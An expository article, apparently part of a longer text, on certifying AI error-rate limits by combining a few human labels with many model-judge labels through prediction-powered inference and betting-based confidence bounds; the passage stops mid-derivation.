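# Calibrating AI risk limits with few human labels and many model-predicted labels

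## What risk control guarantees and how many human labels it needs

Risk control is a family of statistical methods for tuning an AI system so that its average error on future cases stays below a chosen limit, with a stated level of confidence. The operator usually tunes a single number, a threshold. For instance, a question-answering system might release an answer only when its confidence score is above the threshold. To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set, a collection of the system's outputs that people have checked. For many current systems, this checking is slow and expensive. Another model, often a language model acting as judge, can do it far more cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Recent methods combine a few human judgements with many model guesses so that the guarantee holds despite the model's mistakes.

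### Loss, risk and the guarantee

A loss scores one output. In the simplest case the loss $L$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but it can reflect how bad the failure is. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that reads MRI scans and lists possible diagnoses. The loss is 100 for leaving a stroke off the list and 0.1 for leaving off "normal". The risk, written $R(\lambda)$ because it depends on the threshold $\lambda$, is the average loss over future cases. For a system that sometimes withholds its answer, the risk of interest is normally the failure rate among the answers it releases. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines risk this way for a model that answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question to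 a person.

The operator picks two numbers in advance: the risk limit $\alpha$, and the probability $\delta$ with which the procedure may fail to respect it. If $\hat\lambda$ is the threshold that the procedure selects, the guarantee is

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the risk at the selected threshold can exceed the limit only if the operator happened to draw a bad calibration set, which has probability at most $\delta$. An operator who calibrated a hundred systems at $\delta = 0.10$ should expect at most about ten of them to exceed the limit, but would not know which ones.

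The guarantee holds for any model, provided that future cases come from the same source as the calibration examples. A poor model gets a strict threshold and releases few outputs. The limit applies to the average over all cases, so a system that meets a 10% limit may still fail on 30% of the questions about one subject if it does well enough on the others.

### Upper confidence bounds

The average loss on the calibration set, $\hat R$, estimates the risk but can fall below it by chance. An upper confidence bound adds a margin for this, giving a number computed from the data that exceeds the true risk with probability at least $1-\delta$.

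Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest such bound for losses between 0 and 1. The probability that the average of $n$ losses falls short of the risk by $x$ or more is at most $\exp(-2nx^2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $x$ gives the bound

$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The margin is the same whether the losses vary a lot or hardly at all, which makes it wasteful when failures are rare.

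For pass/fail losses there is something better. The number of failures $k$ among $n$ independent examples follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper-Pearson bound works from that distribution directly. It is the largest risk under which a count as low as $k$ would still have probability at least $\delta$:

$$\sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Binom}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\} .$$

Bates and colleagues recommend it for every 0/1 loss. Many analysts instead use the normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the average. The resulting bound is smaller, but it needs a large sample to be valid. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, it fell below the true risk too often, especially when the risk was small. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, saw the same problem with a normal-approximation bound that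 combined 130 human labels with model-predicted ones. The risk exceeded the limit in 18% of trials, while $\delta$ allowed 10%.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

A bound of this kind covers one threshold. If an operator computes bounds for a hundred thresholds and picks the most permissive one that looks safe, the chance that its bound is wrong can exceed $\delta$. One remedy is to split $\delta$ among the candidates. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for 101 confidence thresholds, computing each Clopper-Pearson bound at level $1-\delta/101$ with $\delta = 0.05$. All 101 bounds then hold at once with probability at least 95%, but each is much looser than a single bound would be.

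Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the split by testing in a fixed order:

1. List the candidate thresholds from the one most likely to be safe to the least, without looking at the calibration data.
2. Compute the upper confidence bound for the first, using the full $\delta$.
3. If the bound is below $\alpha$, the threshold passes. Move on to the next one, again with the full $\delta$.
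4. At the first threshold that does not pass, stop. The last one that passed is certified.

Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the bounds at thresholds 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 are 0.07, 0.09 and 0.11. The procedure certifies 0.90 and stops, even if the bound at 0.80 would be below the limit again, at 0.098. If the first threshold fails, the procedure certifies nothing.

The procedure can test every threshold at the full $\delta$, however many there are. To see why, consider the first threshold in the list whose true risk is above $\alpha$. Because the procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, it can certify an unsafe threshold only if this one passes. Passing requires a bound below $\alpha$, and therefore below the true risk, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ if the bound is valid.

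The argument also doesn't need the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises. This matters for systems that withhold answers, because a stricter threshold can remove a larger share of the good answers than of the bad ones, which raises the failure rate among the rest. Bates and colleagues originally assumed a steadily falling risk, but Einbinder and colleagues showed that the same procedure works without that assumption when run in a fixed order.

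The order affects only how much the procedure can certify. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) tests thresholds from 0.99 down to 0.01 in steps of 0.01, starting with short, safe lists of recommendations. A very high starting threshold can fail, though, because it releases few answers and only those count toward its bound. A bound from a handful of examples is above $\alpha$ even if every one of them is correct. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.10$, a threshold needs at least 22 checked answers to pass. In their image-classification experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold that released fewer than 25 calibration examples.

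### Why human labels run short

A human label is a costly judgement that the method treats as the truth, and from which it computes $L$. The best case for a small calibration set is one with no failures at all. The Clopper-Pearson bound then solves $(1-R)^n = \delta$, which gives

$$1-\delta^{1/n} .$$

Certifying a risk of 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 labels, and certifying 0.1% takes 2,995. Tightening the limit tenfold costs about ten times as many labels. (Hoeffding's bound would need 14,979 labels for the 1% limit. Splitting $\delta$ over 101 thresholds would raise the 299 to 758.)

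These counts are minimums, and a system well below the risk limit will often need more labels. If the true risk is 0.5%, half of the 1% limit, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 examples is only about 22%, and a single failure raises the requirement to 473 labels. Bates and colleagues suggest a more realistic target, a bound within 10% of the true risk. They estimate from simulations that this takes around 1,000 examples for a limit of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. These estimates look optimistic for pass/fail losses. At a true risk of 0.001, a set of 10,000 examples contains ten failures on average, and with ten failures the exact bound is about 0.0015, about 50% above the true risk.

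A few thousand labels are manageable if each takes seconds, but some take much longer. To label a long answer, someone may have to check dozens of separate claims, because a single false one can make the answer a failure. A medical image needs a specialist, and sometimes only a biopsy or a later scan can establish the correct label.

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, and checking a judge model's findings against the full record of a run took people about 20 minutes on one benchmark and 30 on another, according to *Counsel* (2026). *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that labelling an earlier dataset took 27.5 minutes and cost 9.20 US dollars per run, based on a reported 84.3 person-hours for 184 runs and a wage of 20 dollars an hour. Its estimate for another dataset is 38 dollars per run. At 27.5 minutes and 9.20 dollars per run, the 2,995 labels for a 0.1% limit would take about 1,370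 hours and cost about 27,500 dollars, with one reader per run and no double-checking. Double-checking is common, however. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, three people labelled every run independently, and the labelling and review together took roughly 800 hours. An operator also has to pay for new labels whenever a new model version changes the outputs.

Risk control assumes that human labels are correct, so errors in them directly affect the certified figure. Even expensive labels can be unreliable. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science read the records of failed agent runs and marked where each had gone wrong. When two of them read the same run, they agreed on which part of the system was responsible 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. Plain pass/fail labels are probably more reliable, because noticing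 a failure is easier than finding its cause.

### A running example

Several 2026 papers on language models, including *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), study systems that release answers above a confidence threshold. For example, suppose the operator of such a system sets $\alpha = \delta = 0.10$ and wants to know whether a particular threshold is safe. People have checked $n = 300$ of the answers released at this threshold. Another $N = 30{,}000$ released answers have labels only from a proxy labeler, a model that guesses whether each answer is a failure. The proxy loss $G$ is 1 when the proxy flags an answer as a failure and 0 otherwise.

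The operator cannot see the true proportions, which are these:

| | Proxy flags it ($G=1$) | Proxy passes it ($G=0$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure ($L=1$) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Good answer ($L=0$) | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Total | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The true risk is 0.08, so the threshold is safe. Misses (failures that the proxy passes) make up 0.02 of all released answers, and false alarms (good answers that it flags) make up 0.01. The proxy therefore agrees with people on 97% of answers, and most users would call it a good judge.

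Start with the human labels alone. The 300 checked answers contain 24 failures on average. With exactly 24, the normal approximation gives a bound of

$$0.08 + 1.28\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{300}} \approx 0.100 ,$$

which is above the limit by less than one part in a thousand. The exact bound is 0.104, and Hoeffding's is 0.142. So the human labels just fail to certify a threshold that is in fact safe. To pass the exact test the sample would have to contain 22 failures or fewer, which happens a little under 40% of the time. The procedure is short of power, the ability to certify a useful threshold when it is safe. Raising that 40% to 80% would take roughly 940 human labels, about three times as many as the operator has.

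### Treating the proxy's labels as true

With 30,000 proxy labels at hand, it is tempting to count them as if people had made them. Statisticians call this imputation. The average proxy loss is

$$0.08 - 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07 ,$$

which is below the real risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula in terms of the judge's accuracy on each kind of output. In this example the proxy catches 75% of failures and wrongly flags about 1.1% of good answers, so its average settles at $0.08 \times 0.75 + 0.92 \times 0.011 \approx 0.07$. The formula contains no sample size. The error of 0.01 is the difference between misses and false alarms, and collecting more proxy labels does nothing to it.

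More proxy labels make the problem worse, because they shrink the margin that might have covered the proxy's error. With 300 proxy labels, a normal-approximation bound would typically be about 0.089, which is above the true risk of 0.08. The bound would fall to 0.076 with 3,000 labels, 0.072 with 30,000, and 0.071 with 300,000. The added labels give a more precise estimate of how often the proxy flags an answer, which is a different quantity from how often the system fails.

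The mistake is harmless at this threshold because 0.07 and 0.08 are both under the limit. But fixed-order testing would continue to more permissive thresholds. Suppose the true risk at one of them is 0.11, with misses of 0.03 and false alarms of 0.01. The proxy average there is 0.09 and the bound from 30,000 labels is about 0.092, so the procedure would pass this unsafe threshold almost every time, although the maximum rate set by $\delta$ is one time in ten.

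In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) compared imputation with valid methods on problems ranging from protein structure to galaxy images. The imputed confidence interval missed the true value in every problem. One problem was to estimate the fraction of the Amazon rainforest that disappeared between 2000 and 2015. Accurate labels required field visits, but satellite-based predictions were available for the whole region. The imputed interval was narrow but did not contain the true fraction.

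Einbinder and colleagues tested risk control with imputed labels. Their system returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and a failure was a set without the correct label. For unlabelled photographs, they substituted the top guess of the same classifier that built the sets, which was right about 81% of the time. Because a classifier's top guess is the label most likely to be in its set, this substitution could hide failures but never add false ones. The naive procedure, which treated these guesses as true labels, produced sets that were too small and violated its guarantee, even though the experimenters had adjusted it to be more cautious.

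A proxy can also overestimate risk. If a judge is wrong on 20% of good and bad answers alike, it will put a true risk of 0.08 at about 0.25, because good answers far outnumber bad ones and more of them are flagged by mistake. The operator then withholds answers needlessly but stays within the risk limit. Misses and false alarms can also cancel, as they did at one setting in the simulations of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), where the judge was equally accurate on good and bad outputs and half of the outputs were good. At other settings, the naive intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

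A proxy is dangerous when it is too lenient, and it is easy to make one lenient by accident. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of accepted and rejected examples in a language-model judge's prompt. On one question-answering dataset, a skew toward acceptance moved the judge's acceptance rate 29.5 percentage points away from the human consensus, while an equal skew toward rejection left it close to that consensus. An operator can detect such a shift only by comparing the judge's labels with human labels. In the running example, the operator can do this with the 300 checked answers, since the proxy can label them too and its average error on them estimates the gap.

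## Correcting the proxy's average with a small human-labelled sample

To close this gap, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023 to add the average of $L-G$ on the human-labelled outputs to the proxy's own average. This is the simplest case of a method they named prediction-powered inference. Let $\tilde G_j$ be the proxy loss on the $j$-th of the $N$ proxy-only outputs, and let $L_i$ and $G_i$ be the true loss and the proxy loss on the $i$-th of the $n$ human-labelled ones. The corrected risk estimate is

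$$\hat R_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde G_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-G_i) .$$

The second average is the correction term. In a typical sample of 300 answers from the running example, the proxy misses six failures and raises three false alarms. $L$ and $G$ agree on the other 291 answers, which contribute nothing. The correction term is then $(6-3)/300 = 0.01$, and the estimate is $0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08$, which equals the true risk.

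### Why the estimate is unbiased for any proxy

An estimate is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the quantity of interest. To prove that the corrected estimate is unbiased, we write the proxy as a rule $g$ that turns an output $X$ into a guess $G = g(X)$, and we write $\tilde X$ for a proxy-only output.

1. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so
$$E[\hat R_{\text{corr}}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}E[g(\tilde X_j)] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E[L_i-g(X_i)] .$$
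2. The operator fixed the proxy beforehand, so $g$ is the same rule for every output and does not depend on the human labels. All the terms in the first sum are therefore equal, and so are those in the second. This leaves $E[g(\tilde X)] + E[L_i-g(X_i)]$.
3. Humans label a random subset, so the proxy's expected error on a checked output is its expected error on outputs in general. The second term becomes $E[L]-E[g(X)]$.
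4. Both samples come from one distribution, so $E[g(\tilde X)] = E[g(X)]$. These two cancel and leave $E[L]$, which is the risk.

The proof doesn't use the accuracy of $g$, so it would work even for a proxy that flags every answer or flags answers by coin toss. It also works for any number of labels, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows for judges that give pass/fail verdicts.

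The correction can fail if the three premises don't hold. Suppose the operator trains the proxy on the 300 human labels until it reproduces all of them. Then $G_i = L_i$ throughout the labelled sample, the correction term is zero, and the operator is back to treating the proxy's labels as true. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) includes a counterexample in which an estimate of this type, with a predictor fitted to the labelled sample, does not converge to the right value as the sample grows. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), Song, Kluger and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when a model predicted house prices from satellite images. When they used the same houses to train the model and to correct it, the confidence intervals were so narrow that they missed the true value too often. Rewriting a judge's prompt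 until the judge agrees with the 300 labels carries the same risk, though there are ways to split the labels so that a proxy can safely learn from them.

The proxy can also change without the operator's knowledge. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that companies often update their language models without notice, so one version may judge the labelled outputs and a later version may judge the rest. If the later version flagged 5% of the answers in the running example instead of 7%, the corrected estimate would average 0.06.

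Random selection is easy to violate because people tend to check the outputs that look suspicious. If they checked only the answers that the proxy flags, one in seven would be a false alarm and none could be a failure that the proxy missed. The correction term would average $-0.14$, giving a negative failure rate. That error is easy to notice, but a milder preference for suspicious answers would produce a wrong rate that looks plausible. An operator who knows each output's probability of selection can correct for the preference by weighting. The assumption of a common distribution fails if, say, the 30,000 answers come from a month with easier questions than the 300. Song and colleagues warn that operators can rarely tell from the data whether these assumptions hold, so they have to ensure that they do when collecting the data.

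A correction term is also specific to the group of outputs used to estimate it. Mozer shows this for an experiment comparing two groups of essays, where a single correction for both groups cancels out of the comparison. The remaining bias is the difference between the proxy's average errors in the two groups, and extra labels do not reduce it. In risk control, the groups are the sets of answers released at different thresholds. At the unsafe threshold described earlier, the true risk is 0.11 and the proxy average is 0.09, so the correction should be 0.02. An operator who reused the 0.01 correction from the stricter threshold would estimate the risk as 0.10. The same human labels can often serve several thresholds, but the operator has to recompute the correction for each one from the answers released there.

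### How much precision the proxy adds

The two averages come from separate, independent outputs, so their variances add. The average of $m$ independent values, each with variance $v$, has variance $v/m$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{\text{corr}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L-G)}{n} .$$

In the running example, $\mathrm{Var}(G) = 0.07 \times 0.93 = 0.0651$. The difference $L-G$ is 1 for a miss, $-1$ for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $0.02 + 0.01 - (0.02-0.01)^2 = 0.0299$. The standard error is

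$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0651}{30{,}000} + \frac{0.0299}{300}} \approx 0.0101 ,$$

compared with 0.0157 for the human labels alone. The normal-approximation bound falls from just above the limit of 0.10 to $0.08 + 1.28 \times 0.0101 \approx 0.093$, and the threshold passes.

Human labels alone have a variance of $0.0736/n$, so reaching the same precision would take about 720 of them, which is the effective number of labels. Equivalently, 123 human labels combined with the proxy would be as precise as 300 without it. Fewer human labels are needed with the proxy because they are used only to estimate the difference in frequency between misses and false alarms, rather than the overall failure rate, and $L-G$ varies much less than $L$.

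The bound will not be 0.093 in every sample. Under the normal approximation, the corrected bound would fall below the limit in about three samples out of four, and the bound from human labels alone would do so in slightly under half. At the unsafe threshold, the corrected bound is typically about 0.125 and would pass about 2% of the time, whereas the uncorrected proxy average almost always passed. These figures are rough because the approximation is unreliable when the correction is based on about nine disagreements. A guarantee needs a bound that holds in finite samples.

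Extra proxy labels now help, but only up to a point:

| Proxy-only labels | Standard error | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0178 | 230 |
| 3,000 | 0.0110 | 610 |
| 30,000 | 0.0101 | 720 |
| 300,000 | 0.0100 | 740 |

Beyond a few thousand proxy labels, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is in the correction term, and only more human labels can reduce it. With 300 proxy labels, the estimate is worse than one from the 300 human labels alone, because the noise in the proxy's average outweighs the gain from using the proxy. The break-even point is about 450 proxy labels.

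Part of this loss is avoidable. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that the original estimate leaves the human-labelled outputs out of the proxy's average loss, although the proxy has judged those too. Including them keeps the estimate unbiased and would raise the effective number in the first row from 230 to about 430, but would hardly change it in the third row.

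A very poor proxy makes the estimate less precise at any $N$. If the proxy's labels were coin tosses, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 0.033, twice that of the human labels alone. A proxy weight, which scales down the influence of an unhelpful proxy, can prevent most of this increase.

### What the proxy should guess

The proof requires only that $G$ be a fixed function of the output, so the operator can obtain it in several ways. A language-model judge usually predicts the loss directly, by classifying each answer as a failure or not. In the photograph experiment of Einbinder and colleagues, the proxy predicted the correct label, and the predicted loss depended on whether the system's set contained that label. $G$ can also be a probability. The correction term still averages $L - G$, so a human-labelled answer that the judge gives a 30% chance of failure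 contributes $L - 0.3$.

The best choice of $G$, when proxy labels are plentiful, is the expected loss given everything the proxy can see, $\mu(X) = E[L \mid X]$. This follows from splitting the variance of the difference into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(L-G) = E[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mu(X)-G) .$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the loss that remains after seeing the input, which no proxy can remove. The second part is zero when $G = \mu(X)$. Song and colleagues note that this choice gives the estimate the smallest variance that theory allows in large samples, when the proxy is averaged over both samples, and that the standard method instead uses the loss at a predicted label.

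The loss at the predicted label can differ widely from the expected loss. For example, the program that lists possible diagnoses for a scan has a loss of 100 if it leaves out a stroke. Suppose a scan has a 95% chance of being normal and a 5% chance of showing a stroke, and the program lists only "normal". The most likely label is "normal", so the loss at the predicted label is 0, but the expected loss is 5% of 100, or 5.

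In the running example, a flagged answer is a failure 86% of the time and a passed answer about 2% of the time. Using these two probabilities as $G$, in place of 1 and 0, would raise the effective number of labels from 720 to about 770. The number would be higher still if the judge could also mark answers as doubtful. Suppose it marked some of the answers it now passes, amounting to 5% of all answers, and 30% of these were failures. The remaining passed answers, 88% of all answers, would then fail only about 0.6% of the time, and the effective number of labels would be about 900.

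These gains depend on the probabilities being roughly right. Van der Laan and van der Laan stress that a score can rank outputs well but be systematically too high or too low as an estimate of the loss. A judge that always reported half the true chance of failure would rank the answers perfectly, but $\mu(X)-G$ would still vary. The correction term removes the average error but not this variation.

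### Where the idea comes from

Survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. They want the average of some quantity over a population, can measure it only for a random sample, and have a rough prediction for every member. The difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, averages the predictions over the population and adds the average prediction error in the sample. Mozer shows that it is identical to the prediction-powered estimate of a mean. Like the proof above, the proof of unbiasedness in *Model-Assisted Survey Estimation with Modern Prediction Techniques* (Breidt and Opsomer, 2017) holds for any prediction method chosen without looking at the sample.

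Unlike risk control, survey statistics usually deals with a fixed population and a prediction for every member, so the average prediction is a known number and the term $\mathrm{Var}(G)/N$ disappears. In risk control the term remains, because the target is future outputs and the 30,000 are only a sample of them.

Simulation researchers know the idea as a control variate. Rearranging the corrected estimate gives

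$$\hat R_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i + \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde G_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\right) .$$

The bracketed term is zero on average, so adding it introduces no bias, but it tends to offset chance error in the human average. Suppose the 300 checked answers contain 30 failures instead of the expected 24, and the proxy flags 26 of the 300 answers instead of 21. The human average is then 0.10, above the expected 0.08. The proxy's average on these answers is 0.087, also above its large-sample average of 0.07, so the bracketed term is -0.017 and lowers the estimate to 0.083.

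*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied control variates to language systems five years before prediction-powered inference was named. It combined human ratings of summaries and answers with automatic metrics, such as a score for word overlap with a reference text. This reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 7–13%, partly because the metrics were weak. For one question-answering system, the correlation between the word-overlap score and human judgement was 0.31. The raters also disagreed with each other, which no metric can remove, so even a perfect metric would have cut the number of ratings only by a factor of about three.

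Better proxies have made the method more attractive. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses control variates to estimate how often people prefer one language model's answers to another's, with a model's preferences as the proxy. With the best proxy weight and unlimited proxy labels, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between human and model judgements. A correlation of 0.31 would save about 10%, and the running example's correlation of 0.79 would save about 62%.

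The third ancestor comes from the statistics of missing data, where the human label counts as missing for most outputs. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, introduced a class of estimators for data that are missing "by design or happenstance". One member of the family now called augmented inverse-probability weighting estimates a mean from all $M = N+n$ outputs as

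$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}G_i + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(L_i-G_i) ,$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if output $i$ has a human label and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is its probability of getting one. Dividing by $\pi_i$ gives more weight to labelled outputs of a kind that people rarely check. When every output has the same probability, $n/M$, the second term is exactly the correction term. The first averages the proxy loss over both samples, which is the improvement that van der Laan and van der Laan recommend.

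This literature also covers cases where the labelling probabilities are unknown. Bang and Robins (2005) discuss "doubly robust" estimators, which give the right answer in large samples if either the model of who gets labelled or the model of the outcome is correct. Song and colleagues note that the original prediction-powered estimate lacks this protection because it assumes every case is equally likely to be labelled. An operator who draws the labelled sample at random knows the probabilities, so doesn't need the protection.

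The three traditions overlap enough that *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) expresses the augmented estimator as a control variate.

### What prediction-powered inference added

For averages, then, prediction-powered inference supplied new names for an old estimator. Mozer matches the vocabularies along these lines:

| Plain description | Prediction-powered inference | Survey sampling |
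|---|---|---|
| Corrected risk estimate | Prediction-powered estimate | Difference estimator |
| Correction term | Rectifier | Mean residual |
| Proxy-only outputs | Unlabelled data | Population, or first-phase sample |
| Corrected estimate with a tuned proxy weight | PPI++ | Generalized regression estimator |

Mozer complains that work on prediction-powered inference does not fully acknowledge this history. The complaint applies more to the later papers than to the first. In the first, Angelopoulos and colleagues state that their estimate of a mean is the difference estimator, and they cite the survey and missing-data literatures.

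By 2023, predictors had become easier to obtain. Breidt and Opsomer wrote in 2017 that statisticians rarely used the difference estimator directly because they rarely had a good prediction method that was independent of the sample. They usually fitted one to the sample itself and relied on large-sample theory to justify the result. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) reports the same shortage in official statistics. A pretrained model meets this need because its developers trained it on other data. Angelopoulos and colleagues built their method around such models, treating them as black boxes.

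The combined method was tested on six scientific problems by counting the human labels needed to establish a finding with 95% confidence. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, it needed 189 labelled images, while the classical method needed 449. With protein structures predicted by the AlphaFold model, the numbers were 316 and 799. The saving was much smaller in a study of gene expression, which needed 764 labels instead of 900. Across the six problems the saving ranged from about 15% to 60%, so the running example's 59% is near the top of that range.

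Angelopoulos and colleagues also extended the correction beyond averages, to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities that solve a convex optimization problem. Most of these are of little use in risk control, because a risk is an average. Their finite-sample version matters more, and it works by putting one confidence interval around the proxy's average and another around the correction term, dividing the permitted failure probability between them, and adding the two intervals. If both intervals are valid without a normal approximation, the combined interval is too.

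## Turning the corrected estimate into a certified threshold

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many samples, but an operator has only one. At the unsafe threshold described earlier, where the true risk is 0.11, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.012. It falls below the limit of 0.10 in roughly one sample in five, which is twice the allowed rate $\delta$. If the true risk were just above the limit, the estimate would fall below it almost half the time. So the operator needs an upper confidence bound on the risk, as with human labels alone.

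The normal approximation gives a bound, but it can fail badly when the proxy rarely errs. Suppose the true risk is 0.105 and the proxy misses failures on 1% of outputs and raises no false alarms, so its average is 0.095. With 130 human labels, there is a 27% chance that the sample contains no misses. In that case, $L-G$ is zero throughout the labelled sample, and so are the correction term and its estimated variance. The bound is then the proxy's average plus a tiny margin for the 30,000 proxy labels, about 0.097, and the unsafe threshold passes.

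Einbinder and colleagues developed two procedures whose bounds hold at any sample size. One, which can be called the block method, works for any bounded loss, and the other, the clipping method, is for pass/fail losses.

### The block method

The finite-sample version of prediction-powered inference is looser because it splits $\delta$ between two bounds, which leaves less than the full $\delta$ for the correction term, and that term depends on few labels. The block method combines both samples into a single list of $n$ numbers, so it doesn't need to split $\delta$.

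The operator splits the $N$ proxy-only outputs into $n$ blocks of $N/n$ outputs each and pairs every block with one human-labelled output. If $B_i$ is the $i$-th block, the combined number is

$$W_i = \frac{n}{N}\sum_{j\in B_i}\tilde G_j + L_i - G_i .$$

In the running example, each of the 300 checked answers gets a block of 100 unchecked ones. If $N/n$ is not a whole number, the operator rounds it down and leaves a few proxy labels unused. The average of the $W_i$ is the corrected risk estimate, and the expected value of each $W_i$ is the true risk. The $W_i$ are also independent, because no output appears in two of them. Any bound for the mean of independent, bounded variables therefore applies and can use the whole of $\delta$.

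The price is a wider range. The block's average is between 0 and 1 and $L_i-G_i$ is between $-1$ and 1, so $W_i$ can be anywhere from $-1$ to 2. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the width of the range, and here it triples:

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} \approx 0.186 .$$

In the running example, the resulting bound is 0.266, compared with 0.142 from the human labels alone. A better proxy wouldn't reduce this margin, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on how often $W$ comes near the ends of its range. Applying the inequality to the individual proxy losses and differences, instead of to the $W_i$, would reduce the factor from three to about two, which is still worse than having no proxy.

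The proxy does reduce the variance, from 0.074 for $L$ to 0.031 for $W$ in the running example. Some older bounds use an estimate of the variance, but a wide range can still make them loose. The empirical Bernstein bound, as given by Bates and colleagues, has an extra term proportional to the range divided by $n$. With 300 labels, this term alone is 0.07, and the full bound is about 0.175.

### Bounding the risk by betting

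Einbinder and colleagues recommend a bound from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). It was designed for data that arrive one at a time, but also works for a fixed sample. The method tests each candidate value $r$ for the risk by betting against it. If a gambler could make a lot of money by betting that the $W_i$ will be below $r$, the true risk is probably below $r$.

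The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before seeing $W_i$, the gambler chooses a stake $\nu_i \ge 0$, using only the earlier values. The capital is then multiplied by

$$1-\nu_i(W_i-r) ,$$

which is more than 1 if $W_i$ is below $r$ and less than 1 if it is above. If $r$ is the true risk, this factor is 1 on average whatever the stake, so the game is fair.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with capital 1 has at most probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$, provided the capital can never be negative. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches $1/\delta$, and let $p$ be the probability that this happens. The expected capital at the end is still 1, but it is also at least $p/\delta$, because the capital is never negative. Hence $p \le \delta$. With $\delta = 0.10$, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the starting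 capital by ten.

The upper confidence bound is the smallest $r$ at which the capital exceeds $1/\delta$ at some point in the sample. The capital is higher for larger $r$, so we can also rule out every value above the bound. The true risk can be above the bound only if the gambler's capital exceeded $1/\delta$ in the fair game, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

Take the typical sample from the running example, with six misses and three false alarms, and test whether the risk could be 0.12. With a stake of $1/3$, the results are:

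| Human-labelled answer | Number | Typical $W$ | Factor at $r=0.12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy and human agree | 291 | 0.07 | 1.017 |
| Miss | 6 | 1.07 | 0.683 |
| False alarm | 3 | −0.93 | 1.350 |

The gambler makes a small profit on almost every answer and takes a few large losses. The final capital is about 30, which is more than 10, so the bets rule out $r=0.12$. At $r=0.10$ the profit on each agreement is smaller and the final capital is about 4, which is not enough to rule out that value. If the misses and false alarms are spread evenly through the sample, the smallest value that the bets rule out is about 0.108.

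The bound changes slightly with the order of the examples, because the capital may peak before the end. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe a variant that averages the final capital over many random orders, but in their experience averaging neither helps nor hurts.

### Why low variance helps, and how large the stakes should be

A short calculation shows how the bound depends on the variance. For a small constant stake $\nu$, the logarithm of the factor is approximately $-\nu(W_i-r)-\nu^2(W_i-r)^2/2$. If $R$ is the true risk and $\sigma^2$ the variance of $W$, the logarithm of the capital after $n$ bets is therefore about

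$$n\nu(r-R)-\frac{n\nu^2\sigma^2}{2} .$$

Setting this equal to $\log(1/\delta)$ and solving gives the margin of the bound over the true risk:

$$r-R \approx \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n\nu}+\frac{\nu\sigma^2}{2} .$$

Small stakes make the first term large, since the gambler earns too slowly. Large stakes make the second term large, since the losses on misses do too much damage. The best choice is $\nu = \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/(n\sigma^2)}$, for which the margin is

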